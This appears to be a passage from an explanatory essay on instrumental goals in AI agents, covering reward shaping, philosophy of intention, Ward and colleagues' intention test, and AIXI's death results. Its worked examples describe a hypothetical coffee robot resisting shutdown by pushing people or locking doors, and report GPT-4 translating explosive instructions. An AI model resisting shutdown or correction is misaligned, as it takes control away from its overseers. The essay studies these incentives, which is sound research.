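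He compares the program with a theory by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, who described systems that always move towards the greatest variety of possible futures. In one of their examples, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole balanced on it, because this keeps more futures open. The cart has no further goal that would be a reason to give up options, whereas the Othello program valued options only as much as its learning had linked them to winning.

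The program also differs from the chess robot and the pi machine. The robot's interest in staying plugged in arises during a calculation, and the robot has to work it out again for each decision. The Othello program's interest in available moves is stored as a number before the game begins. Someone could print the number out, compare it with the other weights, or set it to zero and watch the program play worse. "Unintended instrumental action" is a poor name for this interest, because Hibbard included the feature on purpose and its weight is a standing preference that affects the choice of action in a vast number of positions.

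### When the stored number is wrong

In this made-up example, the preference leads the program to choose a bad move. The program looks only one move ahead. It gives a position 2 points for each extra move it has compared with its opponent, and subtracts 6 points for each corner the opponent could occupy next turn. (Corners are valuable because neither player can flip a disc there.) Ten squares are empty, and the program has two possible moves.

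| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Own moves minus opponent's moves | 6 − 1 = 5 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Corners the opponent could take | 1 | 0 |
| Stored score | 2 × 5 − 6 × 1 = 4 | 2 × (−2) − 6 × 0 = −4 |
| Final result if both sides play perfectly | loses 30–34 | wins 33–31 |

The program plays A because that leaves its opponent only one legal move, but that move takes the corner and wins the game. Full look-ahead would have chosen B. The players could fill the ten empty squares in at most about 3.6 million orders, which a modern computer can check quickly. A game starts with 60 empty squares, and no computer in 1980 could have come close to checking every order.

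One test of whether the program has a goal of its own here is whether it drops its preference for moves when that preference stops helping. That depends on the rest of the machine. A program that relies on the stored score alone will lose the same way the next time it reaches this position. If its programmer adds an instruction to switch to full look-ahead whenever ten or fewer squares are empty, it will play B regardless of the score.

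A program that keeps learning is harder to classify. After enough defeats like this, it might reduce w, the weight it gives to available moves. Move A scores 5w − 6 and move B scores −2w, so the program will choose B once w falls below 6/7, or about 0.86. But if having more moves helps in most other positions, wins there will push w up again. The program settles on a weight that works well on average, and it may keep making the same mistake in this position.

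### A shortcut or a rival goal

Yudkowsky would call the stored score only an approximation to expected utility. On this view, the program that plays A overestimates how much the moves will help it win. That is a false belief, not an extra desire for moves that outweighs its desire to win. Yudkowsky borrows the programmers' term "leaky abstraction" for shortcuts that fail in this way.

If the score is only an estimate, adding it to the utility of winning would be a mistake. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* says that the instrumental values of a series of events have no meaningful sum, because the same good may be counted more than once. For example, someone who pays $20 for a meal they value at $20 has not had $40 worth of good things.

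Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has made the distinction between a guide and an extra goal precise. When the real reward is rare, designers often add bonuses for signs of progress, but these can backfire. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, mention agents that got a bonus for seeing things they found hard to predict and ended up stuck in front of a television that flipped channels at random. In general, the policy that earns the most reward with bonuses included is not the one that earns the most real reward.

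One type of bonus is safe. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s) for how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives:

bonus = γ × φ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. An agent that enters a promising state gains something at once and pays it back later, either gradually while it stays there or all together when it leaves. Over an endless future, with each bonus discounted, the total is −φ(starting state) whatever the agent does, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999, and Lidayan and colleagues extended the result to bonuses that depend on everything the agent has experienced so far.

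The pi machine shows the difference. With the rewritten utility function and a discount factor of 0.9, a separate drive for hardware raised the value of theft from 0.9 to 3.6, above the 2.0 for honest computing. A bonus of the safe type could replace that drive, with φ equal to 3 while the machine holds the computers and 0 otherwise.

Bonus for taking the computers: 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7

Bonus for each later step of holding them: 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3

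The later bonuses, discounted and added up, come to −2.7 and cancel the first one. The theft is still worth only 0.9, so the machine doesn't steal.

This result depends on the machine looking far enough ahead to count the later losses. If it looks only one step ahead, it steals, because stealing scores 2.7 and computing scores 0.2, even though the rewritten utility function favours honest computing. The same stored number therefore acts like a separate drive in a short-sighted machine, though it is harmless in one with unlimited foresight.

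The stored bonus for taking hardware is a problem for Hibbard's remedy of correcting the utility function. Before the correction, stolen hardware would have tripled the machine's output, but a machine that looked only one step ahead needed the bonus to discover this, because taking the hardware scored 0 on the first step. If the designers correct the utility function but leave the bonus unchanged, the machine will keep stealing until they or further learning correct the bonus too. Designers of such a machine would be right to look for a separate motive, although Hibbard told them not to imagine one.

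### Agents that need sub-goals

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether a designer should give an agent the designer's own goal and nothing else. They found that agents with limited abilities often do better with goals that differ from their designers'.

In one experiment, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which reappeared in another corridor each time the bird ate it. The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. It could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, every action looked equally good and the bird wandered at random. The researchers then added a reward for doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place, and searched for the mixture of the two rewards that led to the most worms eaten. The added reward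 didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was as far as it ever needed to. Birds between these extremes gained a lot, and some did at least as well as birds that planned two steps further but were rewarded only for eating.

A second experiment had more striking results. The bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see the worm only when both were on the same square.

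| Type of bird | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 |
| Best mixture of rewards | 0.0745 |
| Keeps track of where it has already looked | 0.1153 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird caught about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than if it had moved at random. The best mixture of rewards had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on variety, and with it the bird caught a worm about every 13 steps.

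The designers used variety as a means of getting worms eaten, but it made up most of what the bird was built to maximise. If someone removed all the worms, the bird would go on touring the corridors. Hibbard's statement that an agent has no goals beyond its utility function is true of this bird, but only because the function now includes variety, the designers' means.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having goals that differ from its designer's, and the bird that could plan eight steps ahead fits this conjecture. Hibbard's framework describes such unlimited agents, so their designers can put only the final goal in the utility function and let the agent calculate the means. Designers of machines that people can build may get better results by including some of the means in the utility function too.

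Natural selection produced something similar in people. In another essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that before the 20th century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an individual's success in passing on genes, including those that relatives share. Yet human brains evolved because they increased that fitness. Sex is pleasurable whether or not it could lead to children, and people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, use this evolutionary perspective to define a good built-in reward function as one that leads to evolutionary success across a range of environments.

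The pleasure of sex was an end for people from the start, as variety was for the bird. Neither began as a means to something else they wanted. No person started out wanting to spread genes, discovered that sex was a way to do it, and then forgot the original purpose. Reaching the end of the level was perhaps also an end from the start for an agent that played the video game CoinRun and ignored the coin.

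Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that means can also become ends within a single mind. He compares goals with genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, are so important that they hardly ever change. Evolution has no "terminal" genes, but you could make some good predictions by treating these genes as terminal and the rest as ways of passing them on. Some early genes are now difficult to replace because later genes adapted to them, and replacing them would break everything that depends on them. Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. People start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them, and those strategies become fixed and lead to strategies of their own.

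The weight in the Othello program could become hard to replace. Suppose a programmer later adds a library of opening moves and a rule for ignoring unpromising lines of play, and tunes both to suit a program that favours having moves available. If someone then discovers a better feature, replacing the old one would spoil the library and the rule, so the old one stays. Ngo judges a goal by how much it influences other goals and how hard it is to replace. Both are matters of degree, whereas Bostrom and Hibbard write as though each goal were either final or derived.

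This account can't be complete for people, because many work for decades in jobs they never grow to love and would stop tomorrow if they no longer needed the money. An agent that can inspect its own goals also has a reason to stop its means from hardening into ends, since each new end competes with the ones it already has. Omohundro expected advanced systems to clarify their goals and write them down for similar reasons. But inspection takes computation too, and a limited agent may not be able to check every sub-goal it has stored.

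### Wanting the end and wanting the means

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people. If you want something and see how to get it, do you also have a separate desire for the means? Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, discusses this using the example of a thirsty man who puts coins in a vending machine. Thomas Nagel found the case puzzling because thirst alone doesn't make anyone push coins through a slot, and adding the belief that coins produce drinks still doesn't explain how the two combine to move the man's hand.

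The desire for soda might combine with the belief and move him directly. Or the two might produce a second desire, to insert the coins, which might then move him. He might also have a standing desire to take the means to whatever he wants. Finlay defends a version of the first explanation. He argues that wanting soda already consists in trying, at least in thought, to bring it about that you drink soda. You look for ways to get it and avoid whatever would get in the way. If you asked the man at the machine what he was doing, he would probably say "getting a drink", and Finlay takes that answer seriously. On this view, the man needs no separate desire to insert the coins. He may want the soda and still not pay for it, if his only coins are a prized collection.

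Finlay cites David Chan, whose article "Are There Extrinsic Desires?" (2004) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Chan argues that the idea of desiring one thing for the sake of another is redundant, because an agent's intentions already explain why the agent pursues the means.

Hibbard could welcome both arguments, since neither philosopher thinks that pursuing a means requires an extra motive. But he wanted to eliminate instrumental goals, and neither argument does that. Finlay holds that wanting the end involves seeking the means, and Chan holds that the agent intends the means. If a goal is something an agent intends to bring about, then getting the coins into the slot is one of the man's goals.

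In his part of *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (Smith and Harcourt, 2004), the philosopher Michael Smith treats instrumental rationality as a kind of coherence between what a person wants for its own sake and what she believes about how to get it. He accepts that there are instrumental desires, but thinks each is just a desire for the end and a belief about the means, suitably related. Cox (2020) examines his reasons in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*.

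One of them is how quickly instrumental desires disappear. Yudkowsky describes someone who pockets his car keys to go and buy chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the supermarket's chocolate, and takes the keys out again. Smith asks why the desire for the means should vanish at once if it was a separate state merely caused by the desire for the end. A discussion on the philosopher Alexander Pruss's blog (2010) presents this as an argument from inertia, on which a separate desire should leave some motivation behind after the person stops believing that the means will achieve the end.

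Cox thinks Smith draws his conclusion too quickly. A light goes off when someone turns off the switch, although the two are separate, and a desire for the means could depend on its causes in the same way. Cox still favours Smith's conclusion that the desire for the means is not a separate desire. If it were, its connection to its causes should sometimes fail and leave behind what he calls "stray instrumental desires", and he says nobody has observed any. A separate desire would also be redundant, since a rational person who wants the end and knows the means is already disposed to act. But he regards the question as empirical, and says advanced enough cognitive science could in principle settle it.

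When we know a machine's design, we can tell which account fits it. Hibbard's ideal agent fits Smith's account because it recalculates the value of having hardware from its utility function and its model, and if either changes, the old value is gone. The Othello program fits the rival account because its weight on available moves is a separate number, learned from earlier games, that can remain after the facts that justified it have changed. This number is not redundant, because without stored scores, a program that looks one move ahead would have no basis for choosing between moves until the very end of the game.

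People may have stray desires after all. Someone who learned to save when she was poor may keep saving when she is rich and has nothing she wants to buy. Cox could reply that this is a habit, or that the woman now values saving for its own sake, and an observer would find it hard to tell these possibilities apart.

Anyone can run the test on the Othello program. Its owner could change only the winning rule, so that the player with fewer discs wins. An agent that could look ahead to the end of the game would immediately start trying to lose discs, and would willingly let its opponent take the corners. The program would keep defending the corners until it had learned new weights.

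## The coffee robot: telling a means from a side effect

Continued power counted as one of the chess robot's means because the robot would leave its cord alone if moving it did nothing to keep the power on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite test, which is whether an agent would still act if the effect were guaranteed without its action. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow when she waters them.

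In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. The test requires only a utility function, a model of the world and a set of possible actions, which is all that Hibbard thought a maximiser contained. So if the test shows that his machines intend their own survival, he can't object that someone has added an extra motive to them.

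### Bob's fire and the robot's off switch

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does. Ward and colleagues give no figures, so suppose the insurer pays $20,000 and the garage was worth $5,000 to Bob.

Burn the garage: 20,000 − 5,000 = 15,000

Leave it alone: 0

Leave it alone, but the insurer pays anyway: 20,000

Leave it alone, but Alice loses her car anyway: 0

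If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would rather keep his garage, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice were going to lose her car anyway, he would still want to start the fire. The loss of her car is therefore a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

Now suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car pleases him as much as $500 would. The fire is then worth $15,500 to him, but if he kept the garage and she lost the car some other way, that would be worth only $500. The loss is still a side effect, because an agent can like an effect without acting for the sake of it.

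Another of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stay on until the coffee is ready, so it resists anyone who tries to switch it off. In this made-up version, coffee has a utility of 1 and no coffee has 0. A robot that stays on succeeds 95% of the time, since the beans sometimes run out. If it doesn't resist, people switch it off so often that it succeeds only 50% of the time. Resisting always keeps it on, but lowers its utility by 0.05 and makes a lot of noise.

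| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Resist | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Don't resist | 0.50 |
| Don't resist, but staying on is guaranteed | 0.95 |
| Don't resist, but the noise happens anyway | 0.50 |

The robot resists because resisting is worth 0.90 and not resisting is worth 0.50. If it were certain to stay on without resisting, not resisting would be worth 0.95, and it would not resist. This shows that it intends to stay on. If the noise were guaranteed, the robot would still resist, so the noise is a side effect.

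By this test, the chess robot and the pi machine also intend their means. If its power were guaranteed, the chess robot would win ten games by playing on, compared with an expected 6.4 if it moved the cord. If somebody were certain to give the pi machine the extra computers while it spent a step computing, it would get 0.2 + 5.4 = 5.6, compared with 5.4 for taking them itself.

The coffee robot's calculation would give the same four numbers for a robot that fetched newspapers with the same chances of success. So when agents with different final goals all resist shutdown for reasons like these, each intends to stay on as a means to its own final goal. This is true even of Hibbard's ideal agent. Ward and colleagues argue more generally that their notion of intention corresponds to the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

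### Acting for several reasons

Alice also gives money to charity. She wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but none of these alone would make her give. Suppose each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If one of the benefits came even when she kept her money, keeping it would be worth 4, so she would still give. The simple test therefore implies that she intends none of them. But if two of the benefits came anyway, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she would keep it.

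For this reason, Ward and colleagues apply the test to sets of outcomes:

1. Take the action the agent chose and an alternative it could have chosen.
2. Pick a set of outcomes of the chosen action, and suppose they would also happen under the alternative.
3. Check that this makes the alternative at least as good as the chosen action.
4. Check that no smaller set would be enough. If none would, the agent intends every outcome in the set.

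Any two of Alice's three benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. Applying the chess robot's test, by checking whether she would still give if one benefit disappeared, gives the wrong answer here. Without the tax deduction, giving would still be worth 8 − 5 = 3, so she would still give, and the same is true for each of the other two benefits. The test therefore implies that she intends none of the benefits, even though together they are her whole reason for giving.

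Step 4, the minimality condition, excludes side effects. Alice's donation also gets her the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about. Helping people, looking good and receiving the newsletter are together worth 8 to her, which is enough to pass step 3, but the set would pass without the newsletter. Similarly, if the noise and the coffee robot's staying on were both guaranteed, not resisting would be worth 0.95, but the noise isn't needed to pass step 3. Without step 4, the robot would count as intending anything that accompanied its staying on.

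The full definition also limits when an agent intends an outcome. With the figures above, people would leave the coffee robot on about 53% of the time even if it never resisted (0.5 ÷ 0.95). On those occasions its resistance makes no difference, so it does not intentionally cause itself to stay on.

An earlier definition of intention, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, gives the wrong answer in such cases. Ward and colleagues test it on a program that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the program, but the program cannot influence whether it happens. The earlier definition implies that the program intends the viewing while the user sleeps, rather than the viewing it causes.

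An agent's intentions depend on its own beliefs. Louis wants to kill his uncle and is driving to the uncle's house to do it. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the man he ran over, because he didn't know who it was.

### What a diagram can show

A causal influence diagram shows some of these results without numbers. Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance events and diamonds for utilities, and an arrow runs from each item to whatever it directly affects. An arrow runs from Bob's decision to the insurance payment, and another from the payment to his utility. His decision also has an arrow to Alice's car, but no arrow runs from the car to his utility.

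Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. They also proved that wherever such a path exists, some choice of numbers makes the agent intend the outcome. A diagram alone can therefore rule out an intention but can't establish one.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had already proved that the same condition governs what they call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a part of the world if it could change its utility by choosing how its decision affects that part, while all the decision's other effects stayed the same.

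An agent can have this incentive over something without intending it. Suppose the coffee robot loses 0.05 utility when it resists because it is penalised for noise. Its decision then affects its utility through the noise, and it has an incentive to control the noise, because resisting silently would give it a utility of 0.95 instead of 0.90. But it doesn't intend the noise, because if the noise were going to happen anyway, not resisting would give it a utility of 0.45, making that option even less attractive than before.

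Everitt and colleagues show how designers could use such a diagram. A program that chooses posts to get clicks may choose ones that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users are easier to predict. In the diagram, a path runs from the posts, through the user's changed opinions, to the clicks. They propose rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of what the user originally liked. The posts may still change people's opinions, but the program no longer gains anything from the change. This remedy changes the utility function, as Hibbard wanted, but the designers found it by tracing the program's means of getting clicks.

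The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it has to know what causes what. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a 2025 critique of ways to detect goals in AI systems, objects that causal models of behaviour assume an agent's utility has no causal connection with other agents' decisions. That assumption would not hold for the coffee robot. If its operators learned that it fought for control of its switch, they might cut off the electricity to the kitchen, and resisting would no longer give it a 95% chance of success.

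### What is left of "unintended instrumental actions"

Hibbard's phrase is right about the designers, who built the robot to get coffee, not to resist. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to design. On this approach, an outcome is intentional if an algorithm is built the way it is in order to cause that outcome.

The phrase is misleading about the robot because it groups staying on, which is a means, with the noise, which is a side effect. Suppose the owner weakens the robot's arms so that it can't push anyone away, but it can still lock the kitchen door at a loss of 0.10 in utility. Locking the door gives it a utility of 0.85, well above 0.50, so it locks the door. But if the owner pads the robot's arms to muffle the struggle, the robot has no reason to look for another way of making a noise. An engineer can therefore usually get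 rid of a side effect by blocking it, but should expect a machine to try another means when one is blocked.

Hibbard could grant all this and still deny that an intended means is a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes between intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and the further intention with which someone acts. Ward and colleagues define only the last, and having a goal may involve more than that.

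*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) offers a way to tell a means from a side effect. A man intends to run a marathon and knows that he will wear down his sneakers. He also intends to get to the track by 9 a.m. He doesn't want to reach the track or wear down his sneakers for its own sake, but he will work out how to get there by nine, and he won't look for ways to wear the sneakers down. His intention to be at the track also restricts his other plans, since he can't reasonably plan to be somewhere else at nine.

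When the coffee robot can no longer push people away, it locks the door, so it seems to treat staying switched on as the runner treats getting to the track. It acts with the intention of staying on, but it has no plan to do so. Bratman thinks intentions are parts of plans that people settle on in advance, and he denies that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. Hibbard's ideal agent settles on nothing in advance, because it recalculates at every step. When it locks the door, it is repeating the same calculation without the option of pushing people away.

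A machine with limited computing power has more reason to plan. Bratman calls the ability to settle on plans "a kind of universal means", because it helps people pursue very different goals. If he is right, keeping a sub-goal in mind and working towards it would itself be useful to agents with different final goals.

But it would be odd to call every intended outcome a goal. A basketball player who takes a jump shot may have to stop on his left foot, but Bratman thinks a skilled player need not intend to, because he plans at a more general level. The test of Ward and colleagues counts the stop as intended, because the shot would be just as good if the player left out that step and it happened anyway. By the same reasoning, the coffee robot might intend each turn of its wheels. It seems best to keep the word "goal" for an intended outcome that an agent would pursue in another way if one way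 failed. Staying on meets this condition even for Hibbard's ideal agent, whether or not that agent has a plan.

Some researchers think even a system that does no planning can have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A system trained by trial and error has a reward in place of a desire, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that led to the reward. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

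The Othello program shows how little an intention may require. Judging by its stored scores, it played the losing move A intending to have more moves than its opponent. If it could have had the same five-move advantage after move B, B's score would have risen from −4 to 10, well above A's score of 4. The extra moves didn't help it win in that position, but an agent can intend a means that doesn't work.

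### Foreseen harm in ethics and law

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. A standard case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that civilians will die. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would have no need to drop his bombs, but the tactical bomber would still have a target to destroy. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* uses a similar test. Even if a terrorist is certain that she will cause a death, she doesn't intend to kill if her action would still have succeeded had everyone survived.

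Suppose the coffee robot breaks a technician's arm while pushing him away. His injury is a side effect if the robot stays on because he is no longer near the switch, but a means if it stays on because he can't work the switch with a broken arm. The doctrine of double effect would not excuse the robot in either case. Its defenders require the good result to be important enough to justify the harm, and they expect whoever causes the harm to keep it as small as possible. A robot whose utility function leaves out injuries has no reason to limit them.

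It is sometimes hard to tell whether a harm is part of the means or only very close to it, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. When the coffee robot succeeds in staying on, its operators lose control of it. If a diagram shows these as a single event, the robot intends both. If it shows them separately, and only staying on leads to coffee, the loss of control is a side effect, even though the two always happen together. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, argues that a person can intend one thing without intending another that is equivalent to it. That may well be true of people, but whether a simple machine intends the loss of control can depend on how we draw the diagram.

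A formal test does avoid one bias in ordinary judgement. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The calculation in Bob's case would be the same if his fire had destroyed a patch of weeds.

Criminal courts need a wider notion of intention. Jeremy Bentham distinguished results that a person intends directly from those he intends only obliquely. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that in murder cases, a result the defendant foresaw as virtually certain counts as one he intended. The trial judge had told the jury that awareness of a "substantial risk" was enough, so the Lords replaced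 the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

If the same standard applied outside murder cases, Bob would have intended to destroy Alice's car, and the coffee robot would have intended the noise. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton wants definitions for machines to cover oblique intent too. For example, a person who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it should not escape a murder charge just because the passengers' deaths did not help the insurance claim. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that a narrow definition can classify unacceptable outcomes as "unintended side-effects", and adds oblique intent to two existing formal definitions.

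That is a good reason to use the wider notion when deciding who is to blame. The narrower notion is better for predicting what a machine will do, because the coffee robot will look for new ways to stay on but not for new ways to make noise.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that designers can also be liable for an output nobody specifically wanted, if their deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. Hibbard wanted to hold designers responsible, and on this view, calling the robot's resistance "unintended" does not excuse them.

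### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers usually can't find a utility function by looking inside a trained system, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of their test. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the system would maximise expected utility after every such intervention and takes an action only when it is strictly better than the alternative.

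They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent kept running to the end, even when the coin was directly in front of it. Since guaranteeing the coin made no difference, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. Showing that getting the coin was no part of the reason would mean checking every combination of outcomes, which isn't practical. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

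The designers of the agent that ignored the coin had rewarded it for getting coins, but it had learned to want something else, if it wanted anything. They didn't intend its run to the end of the level, but the run wasn't a means to getting the coin, so "unintended instrumental action" is a poor description of it.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

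In another trial they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. The researchers then added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey", as an agent with an instrumental goal would.

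In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused to when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make a bomb.

Ward and colleagues see two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. In that case, the test gives the wrong result. Or GPT-4 may have understood from the start, but the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. It may then have intended to instruct the user after all. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A prompt that named C-4 without saying what the user knew would be a useful control. If GPT-4 refused that request too, its original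 refusal would not be evidence that it had intended the user to learn anything.

This difficulty is general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can guess an animal's motives fairly safely, since most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In conversation, we may also have only the model's words, and no other actions, to show which of its statements it believes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that researchers still don't agree on a formal definition of intention, but proposes a quantitative measure of it, which may suit such systems better than a yes-or-no answer.

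*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments on the mechanisms behind deception in language models. It argues that even good evidence of such a mechanism doesn't show that the objective belongs to the model. The objective could come entirely from outside, as "banana" did.

This objection works better against calling something a model's final goal than against calling it an instrumental one. The chess robot's makers gave it the aim of winning, and nobody concludes from this that it has no aim. The robot had to work out for itself that it should stay plugged in. GPT-4 had less to work out, because the researchers had told it that "monkey" must come before "banana". A stronger test would let the model discover the intermediate step itself, as some later experiments on shutdown did.

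## The agent that can be switched off or rewritten: survival and goal preservation derived from utility

The chess robot and the coffee robot resisted shutdown because being off was worth 0 to them and staying on was worth more. A utility function can assign other values, and an agent may then be indifferent to being switched off, or may try to switch itself off. Whether an agent tries to keep its final goals also depends on details of its design. Some maximisers protect their utility function, some would overwrite it at the first opportunity, and some are indifferent.

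### What death is worth

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies survival in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI can learn to predict any world that a computer program could generate, because it considers every program that might be producing its observations. Some of these programs get stuck and never produce another observation, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1.

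Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to the only other. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. When the agent calculates expected value, it adds nothing for the missing 0.1, which is the same as multiplying 0.1 by 0. They proved that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step, even if its designers never specified that reward.

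In a made-up example, every step of life brings a reward of 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

Stay alive: 0.5 + (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.81 × 0.5) + … = 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5

Die: 0

The agent avoids death. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that each step of life brings −0.5.

Stay alive: −0.5 ÷ 0.1 = −5

Die: 0

Martin and colleagues proved two results about an agent that knows how its world works. The agent avoids certain death if no reward is below zero and it has something better to do. If every reward is negative, it takes an action that will certainly kill it whenever one is available.

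Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, adding a constant to a utility function preserves the preferences it describes as long as the constant is added to every outcome. Here, death stayed at 0 while everything else fell by 1, so the result doesn't conflict with the theorem. If each step of being dead also brought −1, death would be worth −1 ÷ 0.1 = −10, and the agent would prefer to live at −5. Designers can avoid the problem by putting a death state in the agent's model and choosing its reward. Otherwise, whether the agent prefers to live depends on their choice of scale.

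Rewards can also be mixed. An agent that expects −0.5 for two steps and 0.5 for ever afterwards accepts the bad steps, because staying alive is worth −0.5 − 0.45 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.1. An agent can also have more than one final goal, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of them without helping with the whole set. Suppose a chess machine gains 0.5 a step from playing and loses 0.7 a step for the electricity it uses. Staying on helps it win games but is worth −0.2 ÷ 0.1 = −2, so the machine would rather be off.

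Martin and colleagues keep Omohundro's word, writing that the range of rewards in a sense sets the strength of the agent's self-preservation drive. It is an odd sort of drive that reverses when someone subtracts 1 from a list of numbers, and Hibbard's description seems better here. A single calculation produces both behaviours, and the agent that seeks death has no wish to live that it must first overcome. Even so, each agent has an instrumental goal by the test of Ward and colleagues. The first intends to stay alive, since a fatal action would be just as good for it if its survival were guaranteed. The second intends to die, since it would be happy with a harmless action if its death were guaranteed. (Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the second kind of agent as a safety device that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, though they admit that such an agent would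 be dangerous too.)

An agent's interest in protecting itself also depends on how dangerous it believes its world is, and the longer AIXI survives, the safer it believes its world to be. Suppose it starts out thinking two worlds are equally likely, one where it has a 10% chance of dying at each step and another that is the same but safe. The agent can never observe its own death, so its only evidence about which world it is in is that it is still alive, which always favours the safe one. After ten steps, the probability it gives to the dangerous world has fallen from 50% to 26%, and after fifty steps to about 0.5%, even if the world really is dangerous.

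Now suppose a shelter would remove all danger but reduce the reward from 0.5 to 0.4 a step. Living in the shelter is worth 4. Living outside is worth 5 in the safe world and about 2.6 in the dangerous one. If the agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely, it values living outside at 3.8 and enters the shelter. If it finds the shelter only after surviving ten steps outside, it values living outside at 4.4 and stays out, although its utility function has not changed. But the agent can't learn from dangers it always avoids, so if it never jumps off a cliff, it can go on believing that the fall would kill it.

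### Four agents with different reasons to stay on

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring compared four types of agent in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates their definitions in his own framework.

| Agent | What gives it utility | When utility counts |
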